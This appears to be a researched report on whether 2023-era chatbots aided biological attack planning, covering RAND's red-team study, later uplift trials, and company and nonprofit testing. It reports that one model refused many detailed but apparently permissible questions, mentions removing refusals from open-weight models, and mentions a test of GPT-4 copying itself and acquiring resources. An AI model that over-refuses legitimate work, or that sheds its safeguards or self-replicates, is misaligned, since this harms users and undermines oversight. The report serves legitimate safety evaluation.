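| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with an LLM averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, so if LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%. The gap was not significant for either model taken separately. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range.

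The LLM A teams scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams in operations (p = 0.14), the largest apparent benefit from an LLM, but half a point lower in biology. Neither difference was statistically significant, and splitting a small set of scores in several ways can be expected to produce a few sizeable gaps by chance.

The chat logs help explain the averages. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. LLM B refused less often, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The LLM B team in the first scenario praised the model in its debriefing and then received the lowest score of the 12. Users' impressions of a chatbot are evidently a poor guide to how much it helped them, which is also a reason to be cautious about what NTI's interviewees reported from their own use.

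The two inexperienced teams scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of the 15 results. But no inexperienced team worked without an LLM for comparison, so the models might have raised these scores or made no difference. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how LLMs affect novices, the group that worried many biosecurity specialists most.

The team that knew LLMs well got the highest score, 5.24. Only four judges assessed its plan, and the plan was not included in the final discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. After reading the logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of published papers rather than to the model.

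### How large an effect the study could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on how many independent results the study has and how much they vary. RAND's study involved about 45 people, but each team produced only one plan, so the main comparison was between four results and eight.

Suppose the standard deviation within each group, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average, is one point. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then √(1/4 + 1/8), or about 0.61 points. With so few teams, a difference has to be about 2.23 times its standard error to reach significance, or about 1.4 points.

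The LLM teams would therefore have had to average about 4.9, against the internet-only teams' 3.5. On the judges' scale, that is roughly the difference between a plan with significant flaws and one with several modest flaws. Even if LLMs improved plans by 1.4 points, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting it, because luck would push the measured difference below that threshold about as often as above it. Splitting the 12 teams evenly would have lowered the threshold only to about 1.3 points.

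Mouton and colleagues give a lower threshold of about 1.0 point, based on the observed standard deviations of 0.58 for the internet-only teams and 0.99 for the LLM teams. The internet-only scores happened to lie close together, but four scores are a weak basis for estimating how much such teams usually vary, so 1.4 is the more cautious figure. The researchers also estimated that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, or about 120 teams.

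The published scores give a 95% confidence interval for the LLMs' effect on plans that runs from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a large improvement from these two models, but weak evidence against a modest one, which could still be important if many people had access to the models.

### The researchers' own caveats

Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams probably affected the scores much more than access to an LLM did. Members had different skills, deadlines and ideas about what their scenario required. One of the four internet-only teams that formed the baseline disputed the premise of its scenario on the first page of its plan, and it got the lowest score of the four. That was also the only scenario in which both LLM teams beat the internet-only team.

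The report concludes that the models could not usefully assist with attack planning, but it does not measure how far they fell short. A reader in January 2024 could not tell from it whether the next generation of models would be able to help or whether that was still years away.

RAND also did not test models without safeguards. LLM A's refusals sent its users back to the web, so the null result may be partly due to its safeguards rather than to gaps in its knowledge. SecureBio's hackathon had shown that people could remove such refusals from a model with published weights, so RAND's result cannot be applied to models altered in this way.

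No one attempted the laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues expected carrying out a plan to be harder than writing one, and wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

### From October's warning to January's reassurance

RAND's October report described the chat logs because RAND had not finished the comparison. In its newsletter, RAND said that LLMs could produce "concerning outputs that could assist in planning a biological attack", but that it remained to be seen whether these went beyond the harmful information already online. RAND's summary of the report, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, also left the question of operational impact to future research.

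By January, RAND was calling the same kind of output "unfortunate" rather than harmful, because it generally matched what anyone could find online. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), another issue of the newsletter, reported that the results suggested LLMs "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a group outside government.

The two reports are compatible. A chatbot can give alarming answers without improving anyone's plan, and the October report said it was not yet known whether chatbots improved plans. But readers who saw only one of the newsletters would have got very different impressions depending on which one they read. January's wording also claimed more than the data supported, because a study with 12 teams cannot distinguish no increase in risk from a moderate one.

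Critics said the October report overstated the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that it oversimplified what it takes to make a biological weapon. An LLM might save some time compared with a search engine, he wrote, but the attacker would still have to do the hard laboratory work.

The news site DailyAI reported that the January study confirmed LeCun's view. The results fit his remark about search engines, since the LLM teams did no better than the others, but they could not confirm his point about laboratory work, which the study didn't test. In March, Walsh warned policymakers not to treat RAND's results or OpenAI's similar ones as conclusive, and suggested using them to design better research.

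### RAND's later work

The LLMs of summer 2023 are now more than three years old, and RAND has since published much more pessimistic assessments. At the end of 2025 it released a paper in which Brent and McKelvey argue that current models already increase the risk of biological weapons, nearly the opposite of what RAND concluded in 2024. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work to build a bomb, and use his case to question how much practical skill an attacker needs beforehand. Their argument relies on historical cases and has no comparison group, so it gives more reason to doubt how people interpreted the 2024 study than to doubt its scores.

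In an August 2026 report, RAND proposed nine ways to reduce the risk of people using AI to design and release a biological weapon. The report describes this risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

RAND has also run a much larger controlled trial, though on cyberattacks, commissioned by the British government's AI Security Institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. On the easiest sequence of tasks, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone in either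 group completed the harder sequences.

A trial has little chance of showing that AI helps when almost everyone fails. RAND's study had a milder form of this problem, since most plans scored below 4. A model could have improved one part of a plan without improving the whole plan much if other parts had serious flaws.

### Newer trials of planning and computer tasks

Later trials of biological work done on paper or on a computer have found larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including a controlled trial in which participants' uplift was 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4, without a formal statistical test. Both models came out almost two years after the ones in RAND's study.

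The strongest result comes from SecureBio's study with the company Scale AI, the source of the 4.16-fold figure for novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 novices for eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using LLMs and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without LLMs. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

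The uplift in accuracy had a 95% confidence interval from 2.63-fold to 6.87-fold, and even the lower figure is a substantial effect. The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but this comparison is less reliable because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting all the help they could from the models, or were overruling correct answers.

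These tasks had answers that the researchers could mark as correct, whereas RAND's judges assessed complete plans. A model can do very well on such tasks and still leave gaps in a plan. The results do not contradict RAND's, but they are a reason not to assume that repeating its study with current models would produce the same outcome.

Researchers still run small planning trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one in which novices planned a hazardous biology project with either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The company wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the help people could already get, so it used another LLM as the baseline instead of the internet. Reflection reports that the results are not statistically significant.

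### Novices in real laboratories

RAND's study did not test laboratory work, but researchers have since begun to test people in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, compared five people who had an AI reasoning model with five who had only the internet. The group with AI tended to do better, but the study was too small to show that the AI was the reason.

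The largest trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it as a test of whether models that score highly on benchmarks would also help novices in the laboratory. One of METR's researchers worked on the trial with the research organisation Active Site. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial. Active Site consulted the Forum on parts of the design but gave it no authority over them.

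In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 153 people to work with the internet alone or with leading LLMs as well. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions, a possible total of almost 24,000 hours for the group and more than six times RAND's maximum. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus. The researchers had the companies' extra safety filters switched off, so they largely avoided the problem RAND had with refusals.

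The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. But the LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

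Even this trial had too little statistical power for its main question because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, but only nine people finished the sequence. The researchers calculated afterwards that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

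They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Like RAND's result, this is evidence against a very large effect, but is consistent with a moderate benefit or none.

Researchers from RAND and SecureBio later examined why the LLMs had not helped more. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list before doing the work by hand. In the original records, 56 people in the LLM group appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

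*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports, based on the participants' notebooks, that many people had requested the correct materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

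The models had often given bad advice on this choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. These figures cover only the LLM group, so they show where its members went wrong but do not measure an advantage over the internet. They are still a specific reason to expect more uplift from newer models, and they weaken the argument that a lack of tacit knowledge alone held the novices back.

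A larger uplift in the laboratory might increase the risk to the public by a smaller factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in novices' success, in a hypothetical repeat of the trial, with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

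## Did the reports pass on the AI companies' findings?

SecureBio and RAND ran their own tests, but the organisations that did not may have been repeating the AI companies' warnings. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could help with weapons before any nonprofit published a test of whether chatbots could help with biological misuse, and Anthropic spent much of the first half of 2023 testing its own models. If NTI or the Johns Hopkins Center only repeated these companies' findings, a legislator who read a company's warning and then a nonprofit's would have counted the same evidence twice.

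### What the companies had published

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to look for problems in early versions of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, more than 50 people took part, from fields including cybersecurity, law, healthcare and biological risk. OpenAI published the report in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing a model's risks and safeguards. One section covers nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons.

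For that section, testers chose a set of questions to try on both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without making the information less accurate. OpenAI expected this to be most helpful to people with no formal scientific training. But many answers were too vague or impractical to use, longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and an attacker would still need equipment and materials that are hard to get.

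OpenAI had compared its model with web search, which the MIT classroom exercise three months later did not do. But it published little that would help a reader judge the comparison, leaving out the number of questions, the average time saved and the number of testers who worked on biology. It also reported a single result for all four kinds of weapon, so most of the hours saved could have come from chemistry. And it had chosen the testers for their expertise, so they knew what to ask and could spot a wrong answer more easily than a novice could.

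Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on 26 July 2023, reported that the company had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts used a private version of the model without the public product's monitoring. They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though not often in most of the areas they studied, and that larger models did better.

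Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than the internet alone would. This was a judgement rather than a measurement, since a test against a search engine was among the experiments it still wanted to run. Anthropic thought the effect was "likely small today" but growing, and that the danger could become real within two to three years. It also reported that changes to the model's training and extra filters had reduced harmful answers. It gave no scores for these findings and did not name the experts, saying the details were highly sensitive.

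A day earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had described the same project to a Senate subcommittee. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, said that current models could fill in some of the steps that a person could not learn from Google or textbooks, but "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that there was a substantial risk of models filling in all the missing steps within two to three years. The testimony gave rough yearly growth rates for computer chips and algorithms but no data on how quickly models had been improving at biology, so the senators could not use it to check his forecast. He offered more detail in private briefings.

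Anthropic later ran the kind of comparison it had called for. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small controlled study in which novices with Anthropic's newest model did somewhat better than novices without a model. Even the best plan from a novice with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

### What the nonprofits cited

In the passage on the risks of LLMs in NTI's study, Carter and colleagues cite only one test of chatbots for biological misuse, the MIT classroom exercise (endnote 46). They cite it again in endnote 73, where they argue that more life sciences suppliers should check their customers. None of the study's 79 endnotes refers to OpenAI's system card, Anthropic's account or Amodei's testimony.

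The exercise had no comparison group, but that matters less for NTI's purpose. Carter and colleagues cited it to show that chatbots had made a particular kind of suggestion to users, which a single session can show. They did not cite it to prove that the suggestion would help anyone more than a web search would.

Carter and colleagues do cite material from AI companies in their endnotes, including Anthropic's paper on training a model to follow written principles, its announcement of Claude 2, and OpenAI's programme of rewards for people who report flaws. Endnote 78 cites a White House summary of the companies' safety commitments and Google's announcement of the Frontier Model Forum, and endnote 79 cites Google's announcement again. NTI used these two notes to support statements that leading developers had promised to invest in safety and that some had begun working with outside experts.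 NTI was passing on the companies' promises, and it offered no independent evidence that the companies were keeping them.

Carter and colleagues also wrote that current models seem most useful to people with less expertise. OpenAI had written much the same about weapons. But NTI's endnote for the statement lists three studies of productivity among programmers, office workers who write, and customer service staff. None of them concerned biology, and a tool that helps a new call-centre employee may not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

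NTI also left out the company result most relevant to its own findings, a comparison of chatbots and web search that OpenAI had published seven months earlier. NTI's interviewees disagreed about whether chatbots added much to web search. OpenAI's comparison was weak, but it would have helped readers see that a chatbot can save an attacker time without providing anything new. An organisation trying to amplify the companies' message would probably have used it.

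The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security relied even more on other people's reports. In its account of its November meeting, it wrote of increasing evidence that AI models can help scientists design and carry out biological experiments, and cited five sources. Three are the reports by NTI, CLTR, and Moulange and colleagues, which contain no original tests of chatbots. The fourth is a Microsoft Research study of how useful GPT-4 is in science, and the fifth describes an LLM connected to chemistry software.

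Only the Microsoft study is a company's evaluation of a chatbot, and it covered scientific discovery rather than misuse. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and two Microsoft employees attended the meeting, so the company was not a disinterested source, although its interest in a study like this was in showing that GPT-4 was useful. The chemistry paper came mainly from university researchers. OpenAI thanks one of its authors, Andrew White, as an outside tester in its report on GPT-4.

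The Center's footnote cites NTI's report, where the test of chatbots and biological misuse is the MIT exercise. Sandbrink's paper and Helena's account of its work also mention that exercise.

| Document (2023) | Evidence cited | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues, for NTI | MIT classroom exercise, cited twice | MIT and SecureBio |
| | Three studies of productivity at work | Mostly university economists, some with company co-authors |
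| Johns Hopkins Center, meeting report | Study of GPT-4 in science | Microsoft |
| | Paper on an LLM with chemistry software | Mainly university researchers |
| | Reports by NTI, CLTR, and Moulange and colleagues | Nonprofits and academics |
| Rose and Nelson, for CLTR | Expert assessment of AI tools, mainly specialised biological ones | CLTR |
| Sandbrink | A question he put to ChatGPT | Sandbrink |
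| | MIT classroom exercise | MIT and SecureBio |
| Helena | MIT classroom exercise | MIT and SecureBio |

The groups did amplify something in 2023, but it was mainly one another's work. Three of these five documents used the MIT exercise.

The clearest case of a nonprofit building on a company's test result is from 2024. Pannu and colleagues used scores from OpenAI's controlled study to suggest that future models could help attackers.

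### Contact without citation

NTI may have learned things in conversation that its footnotes don't show. Its list of participants includes Sarah Shoker of OpenAI, the only person OpenAI credits with red-teaming GPT-4 on non-proliferation and national security, the subject of the system card's section on weapons. The list also includes Logan Graham, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, and two senior people from Gryphon, which had red-teamed Anthropic's models. NTI therefore had access to people with direct knowledge of both companies' tests, and could have heard about results that it was not free to cite.

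One view in NTI's study, that LLMs are faster than a web search but add little to it, resembles OpenAI's finding. Shoker may have told NTI this, another interviewee may have read the system card, or a biologist may have reached the same conclusion after a few hours of using ChatGPT. Carter and colleagues did not attribute opinions to individuals, so nobody outside the project can tell which happened.

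Inglesby's testimony to the Senate is harder to judge because he did not identify the nongovernmental studies he called "quite worrying". Amodei had told senators in July that Anthropic had briefed officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results disquieting. Anthropic and Gryphon are both nongovernmental, so Inglesby may have meant their work, but he could equally have meant the MIT exercise or RAND's preliminary report. If he meant Anthropic's tests, the senators heard about the same undisclosed results twice in four months, the second time from an independent expert.

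Biosecurity experts also gave information to the companies. Anthropic began its project by having outside specialists define which information was dangerous and how accurate it would have to be to cause harm. The company's findings therefore depended on the specialists' beliefs about how attacks work. If those beliefs were wrong, a nonprofit that shared them would probably still have found the results convincing. A few of NTI's interviewees, including some who knew LLMs well, complained that biosecurity experts' reluctance to describe risks in detail was holding back efforts to reduce them.

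NTI could also have softened a sentence or removed an example in response to Google DeepMind's comments on its draft, and readers couldn't tell from the published study.

### The outside testers

OpenAI thanks 41 outside testers of GPT-4 by name. None of them is an author or listed participant of NTI's study, or a guest at the Johns Hopkins meeting. The list also does not include Esvelt, Sandbrink, CLTR's Rose and Nelson, or the three researchers who led RAND's study. But OpenAI does not give the testers' employers, so other staff of a large organisation such as RAND could be among them. More than 50 experts took part, so at least ten are unnamed.

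The system card identifies one nonprofit as a tester, the Alignment Research Center, which studies risks from advanced AI. It examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. The group was not a biosecurity organisation, and these tests did not involve biology.

Anthropic named none of its experts, but Gryphon identified itself as one through Casagrande's statement to the Senate. Anthropic may have used others. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* mentions that the company had given selected researchers special access to Claude since 2022, before it was on sale. Some of them could have worked at biosecurity nonprofits and tested the model without publishing anything.

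Gryphon continued to work for AI companies. OpenAI and Gryphon designed the biological questions and marking schemes for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) together. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer the questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of the model that did not refuse risky requests. In a separate automated test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, GPT-4o scored 69%.

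If staff at several nonprofits tested models under confidential contracts in 2023, those nonprofits deserve credit for more testing than their publications show. Their warnings might also be better informed than they seem, because a person learns more about a model from questioning it for weeks than from reading a few papers.

But the same discovery would also mean their reports were less independent of the companies. A tester under contract usually works on the company's model, follows an agreed plan, and may need permission to publish. If that tester told NTI in an interview that the risk was serious, the opinion would rest partly on company-led testing. Readers would not know this, and might treat NTI's report as confirmation of a company's warning when both drew on the same tests.

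Gryphon's scientists tested Anthropic's models, took part in NTI's study and commented on its draft, and helped judge the attack plans in RAND's study. A colleague attended the Johns Hopkins meeting, and Gryphon's Casagrande gave a statement to the Senate. A policymaker who came across all of this within a few months could easily have overestimated how many separate groups had first-hand evidence. The overlap affects RAND's scores least, because the judges followed a common procedure and the internet-only teams provided a comparison, while opinions in an interview study have neither safeguard.

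### The order of events

These groups discussed Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, more often than any other American policy. It required developers to tell the government about models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and to share the results of any red-teaming. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also called for studies of AI and biological risk, including one by the National Academies. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

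| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, testifies to the Senate |
| March | OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 system card |
| June | The MIT exercise and Sandbrink's paper appear |
| 21 July | The White House announces voluntary commitments by seven AI companies |
| 25–26 July | Amodei testifies and Anthropic describes its tests |
| August | NTI holds its workshop |
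| October | RAND's preliminary report, SecureBio's hackathon and NTI's study appear |
| 30 October | President Biden signs the executive order |
| 8 November | Inglesby testifies to the Senate |
| 29 November | The Johns Hopkins Center holds its meeting |

The Johns Hopkins meeting, Inglesby's testimony and the January 2024 release of RAND's full results all came after the order, so they cannot have influenced it. NTI launched its study at about the time the order was signed. Officials write an order of this length over weeks or months, so the published study is very unlikely to have changed it.

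NTI's findings could have reached the White House earlier. Greg McKelvey, then assistant director for biosecurity at the White House science office, is on NTI's list of participants, and NTI discussed its preliminary findings and recommendations at the August workshop. McKelvey may have passed ideas from the project to colleagues working on the order, and may also have given NTI a sense of what the government was likely to do. The list shows only that McKelvey and NTI were in contact. By the end of November McKelvey had moved to RAND and attended the Johns Hopkins meeting as a RAND employee.

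The AI companies could report their findings to the government without a nonprofit's help. Amodei told the Senate in July that Anthropic had already briefed officials. Anthropic had also advocated for the voluntary commitments of 21 July, in which companies agreed to internal and external tests for risks including biosecurity. These commitments preceded NTI's workshop and came three months before the order. The order's rule on sharing red-teaming results looks more like a continuation of the commitments than a response to anything NTI wrote.

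Amodei noted that Matheny had mentioned some similar concerns in the March testimony, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and more than four months before Anthropic described its tests. Matheny therefore cannot have been repeating a published result from either project, though he could have heard about Anthropic's work in a private conversation, since it had begun by then.

The companies' published tests explain the order's lower threshold for biological models less well than its other parts, because those tests dealt with chatbots. Sandbrink had argued for treating biodesign tools separately in a paper made public in June. Officials had time to read it, but they could also have heard the argument from government scientists or other experts, and the order does not cite its sources.

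## Why most groups did not run tests

Most biosecurity nonprofits discussed chatbots in 2023 without testing them. Their staff have said very little about why, so most explanations are inferences from what the groups could have done and what they did instead. The best-documented obstacles are legal limits and the danger of spreading harmful information, because NTI's interviewees discussed both at length.

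### Access to the models

Before a model's release, outsiders could test it only if the developer invited them, so nonprofits published no independent tests of unreleased models. But anyone could use ChatGPT, and the MIT class and SecureBio's hackathon both used models that were already public.

A biosecurity group that planned to ask a public chatbot hundreds of questions about misuse still had reason to worry about losing its account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, explain that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and other researchers feared lawsuits. Outsiders also struggled to tell whether the model had refused a question or a separate filter had blocked it.

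Longpre et al. wrote about AI researchers in general and based some of their observations on informal discussions with colleagues. Their account makes it plausible that company rules discouraged some biosecurity groups from testing, but it does not come from those groups. The rules evidently did not stop the MIT exercise.

### Skill and cost

SecureBio had to build a technical team to create evaluation tools. *Call notes with SecureBio* says it "bootstrapped" the team and brought in AI companies and METR to help. By the end of 2025 its staff covered virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy, and SecureBio said this mix let it run several large projects at once.

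Policy groups had fewer such people. NTI's 2023 study had five authors. Three worked for NTI, as a vice president, a programme officer and a technical consultant, and the other two were a science policy consultant and a researcher at the University of Birmingham. Hiring a team like SecureBio's would have taken much of the year.

A lack of machine-learning staff could explain why a group did not build a benchmark or retrain a model, but not why so few groups ran a basic comparison. The simplest tests needed hardly any knowledge of machine learning, since participants only typed questions into a chatbot. A fair comparison depends more on experimental design, a routine skill in a school of public health like the one the Johns Hopkins Center belongs to.

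Cost is a better explanation for the shortage of large studies. The three tests by nonprofits differed enormously in how much of their participants' time they could use:

| Test | Participants | Most time per person | Most time in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise | 9 to 12 | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| SecureBio's hackathon | 17 | 3 hours | 51 hours |
| RAND's controlled study | about 45 | 80 hours | 3,600 hours |

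RAND's maximum was 300 times that of the classroom exercise, and RAND also needed eight judges. The table excludes staff time spent designing the tests and analysing the results.

A group could have chosen something in between. For example, it could have recruited 40 people, given half of them a chatbot as well as the internet, and let everyone work for three hours, for a total of 120 hours of participant time. If 30% of the internet-only group and 75% of the chatbot group had completed the task, a study of this size would probably have detected the difference. It would often have missed a smaller effect, but the group could have used it to check the most dramatic claims.

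Someone with the right expertise would still have had to mark the answers. In their letter to the US standards agency, Esvelt and colleagues said that relying on people as red-teamers and scorers was a key limit on how far such exercises could grow. They suggested having AI models do some of the questioning and marking. A modest grant could pay for some technical work. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records an award of $37,000. Cost may have deterred other groups, but this is an inference.

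### What the groups were for

The groups' purpose explains the lack of testing better than their budgets do. Prospect's *Could AI make the next pandemic deadlier* profiles Jaime Yassif, who oversees NTI's biology programme and co-wrote its 2023 study. Yassif wanted "interventions that have teeth". The article gives two examples, neither of which depends on measuring what a chatbot can do: software that helps DNA companies screen customers and orders, and a UN-backed international procedure for investigating where an outbreak came from.

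The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described its plans in similar terms. After its November meeting, it intended to continue its outreach "to advance agreement around future safety requirements". The following April, it joined NTI, the Federation of American Scientists and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs in advising a US commission on biotechnology (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, 2024).

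The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the government to develop better tests. In its December 2024 reply to the US AI Safety Institute, it requested a standard set of tests for dangerous abilities, ways to verify that safeguards work, and tools for finding highly sensitive biological data in training sets.

These statements are good evidence of what NTI and the Center were trying to do. They do not show that either group considered a test and rejected it as outside its remit, though that is a reasonable guess. Groups also partly choose their remit. RAND, which also exists to inform policy, ran a controlled study, and SecureBio, which had no chatbot projects in late 2022, published two tests the next year.

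Some people also felt that time was short. Mark Dybul, who chaired Helena's Bellagio meeting in May 2023, told the news site Science|Business that it was important to act because the timescale was now "months, not years or decades". He was arguing for action in general and did not give the short timescale as a reason to skip testing. But someone who shares his view may see little point in a careful study of one model, since a better model could appear before the results do. Rapid progress is also a reason to run quick tests and repeat them.

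### Law and dangerous information

NTI's interviewees doubted that anyone could test the most serious risks realistically. Carter and colleagues give the example of testing whether an LLM could acquire a controlled chemical. Testers would have to let it try, which would be illegal. They could use a harmless chemical instead, but success would not prove that the model could also get the controlled one.

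Ideas for new biological hazards raise a similar problem. Testers can check whether a model will suggest them, but it might be irresponsible to find out whether they would work. A tester may therefore record an alarming answer without knowing whether the danger is real.

Sharing the material for a test may also be illegal. Export-control laws cover technical information that someone could use in a biological weapons programme, and can restrict what specialists tell AI developers and testers. Experts who knew the software for screening DNA orders were already unsure whether the rules applied to it, and Carter and colleagues expected the same confusion over new tools for reducing AI risks. Several interviewees wanted governments to clarify the law. SecureBio now mentions taking legal advice on such rules in its published principles for testing models. A small policy group might find that advice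 hard to afford.

These legal and ethical limits rule out some tests but allow many others. Neither RAND's study nor the MIT exercise required anyone to obtain or make anything dangerous. Esvelt and colleagues suggested testing dangerous abilities in secure environments, and using stand-in tasks where even secure environments would not be enough, as with some laboratory experiments. The limits explain why nobody tested a complete attack, but not why so few groups compared a chatbot with a search engine.

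Even a harmless test could create an information hazard, because a good set of questions could help someone get around a model's safeguards. Many of NTI's interviewees still wanted specialists to prepare such material, because developers cannot guard against risks that nobody will describe to them. Some complained that experts' reluctance to be specific was slowing this work and increasing uncertainty about the size of the risk.

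The interviewees disagreed about who should handle the material. A few wanted the most sensitive work done inside intelligence or security agencies. Others preferred government-backed cooperation with a small group of trusted developers and institutions, and one suggested a formal arrangement independent of governments. Because there was no agreed place to do the work, each nonprofit had to decide for itself what was safe to test and publish.

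A SecureBio employee commented on the LessWrong essay *Propaganda or Science* that people who work on biological risk base their views partly on evidence they cannot share, and that outsiders need to allow for this. But the employee conceded that someone who has misunderstood a secret example is still wrong. Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find, which is a reason for more than one group to look at the evidence.

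### Whether nonprofits would have been more independent

Many people wanted someone other than the companies to do the testing. Around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute and about a dozen other civil society groups declared that "companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". Longpre and colleagues quote this statement and add that the conflict of interest remains if a company chooses the outside testers it hires. They also had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to join its access programmes.

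The LessWrong essayist 1a3orn distrusted the nonprofits instead. In the essay, 1a3orn called their research on open models "more advocacy than science" and blamed their funder, Open Philanthropy. Replying to the SecureBio employee, 1a3orn argued that an organisation that uses secret information to push for new laws must be beyond reproach in its evidence and funding, and that it should state what would count against its view and pay trusted critics to work with it.

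Other readers defended the funder. One had worked for 18 months at a research organisation that Open Philanthropy supported, and could recall only one project that had come from the funder. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also paid for research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. These accounts weaken the charge that Open Philanthropy bought particular results, but it could still have introduced a milder bias by funding people who already shared its worries.

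A company usually benefits when its product looks safe, and a group that campaigns against biological threats may attract more support when the threat looks serious. A test's design can limit both biases. The design of RAND's study allowed for a finding that chatbots gave no benefit, and the study found none. The design of SecureBio's hackathon ruled out that finding, however honest the researchers were. A nonprofit's test would have been more credible than a company's private one if the nonprofit had published its method and included a fair comparison.

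SecureBio has since adopted rules that address some of these concerns. It lets developers check its reports for confidential business information before publication, and it tells readers whether any cuts materially affect the conclusions. When it can disclose its results, it publishes its own report alongside the company's so that the company cannot present the findings out of context. It also says publicly if it thinks it had too little access to judge a model properly.

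### The case for dividing the work

After the November meeting, the Johns Hopkins Center came close to defending the arrangement. It wrote that developers understood their models best, while biosecurity experts best understood the threats. It did not want the arrangement to be permanent, and expected developers to gain biological expertise over time while the government learned more about AI. On this view, a policy group could achieve more by telling developers what to look for than by running an amateurish test.

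Gryphon's work shows how well the arrangement could function. Casagrande wrote that besides red-teaming, the firm had run controlled experiments and developed reusable evaluations. Specialists working with a developer could use models and settings that the public never saw. NTI's 2026 working group still divides the work in much the same way.

The arrangement works for the public only if the results are made public. In 2023 companies published few numbers, and there was no forum where they might have shared more with biosecurity experts. Science|Business reported before the British summit that no independent body was checking the companies' work. The Center itself wanted independent evaluators, but some group still had to take on that role.

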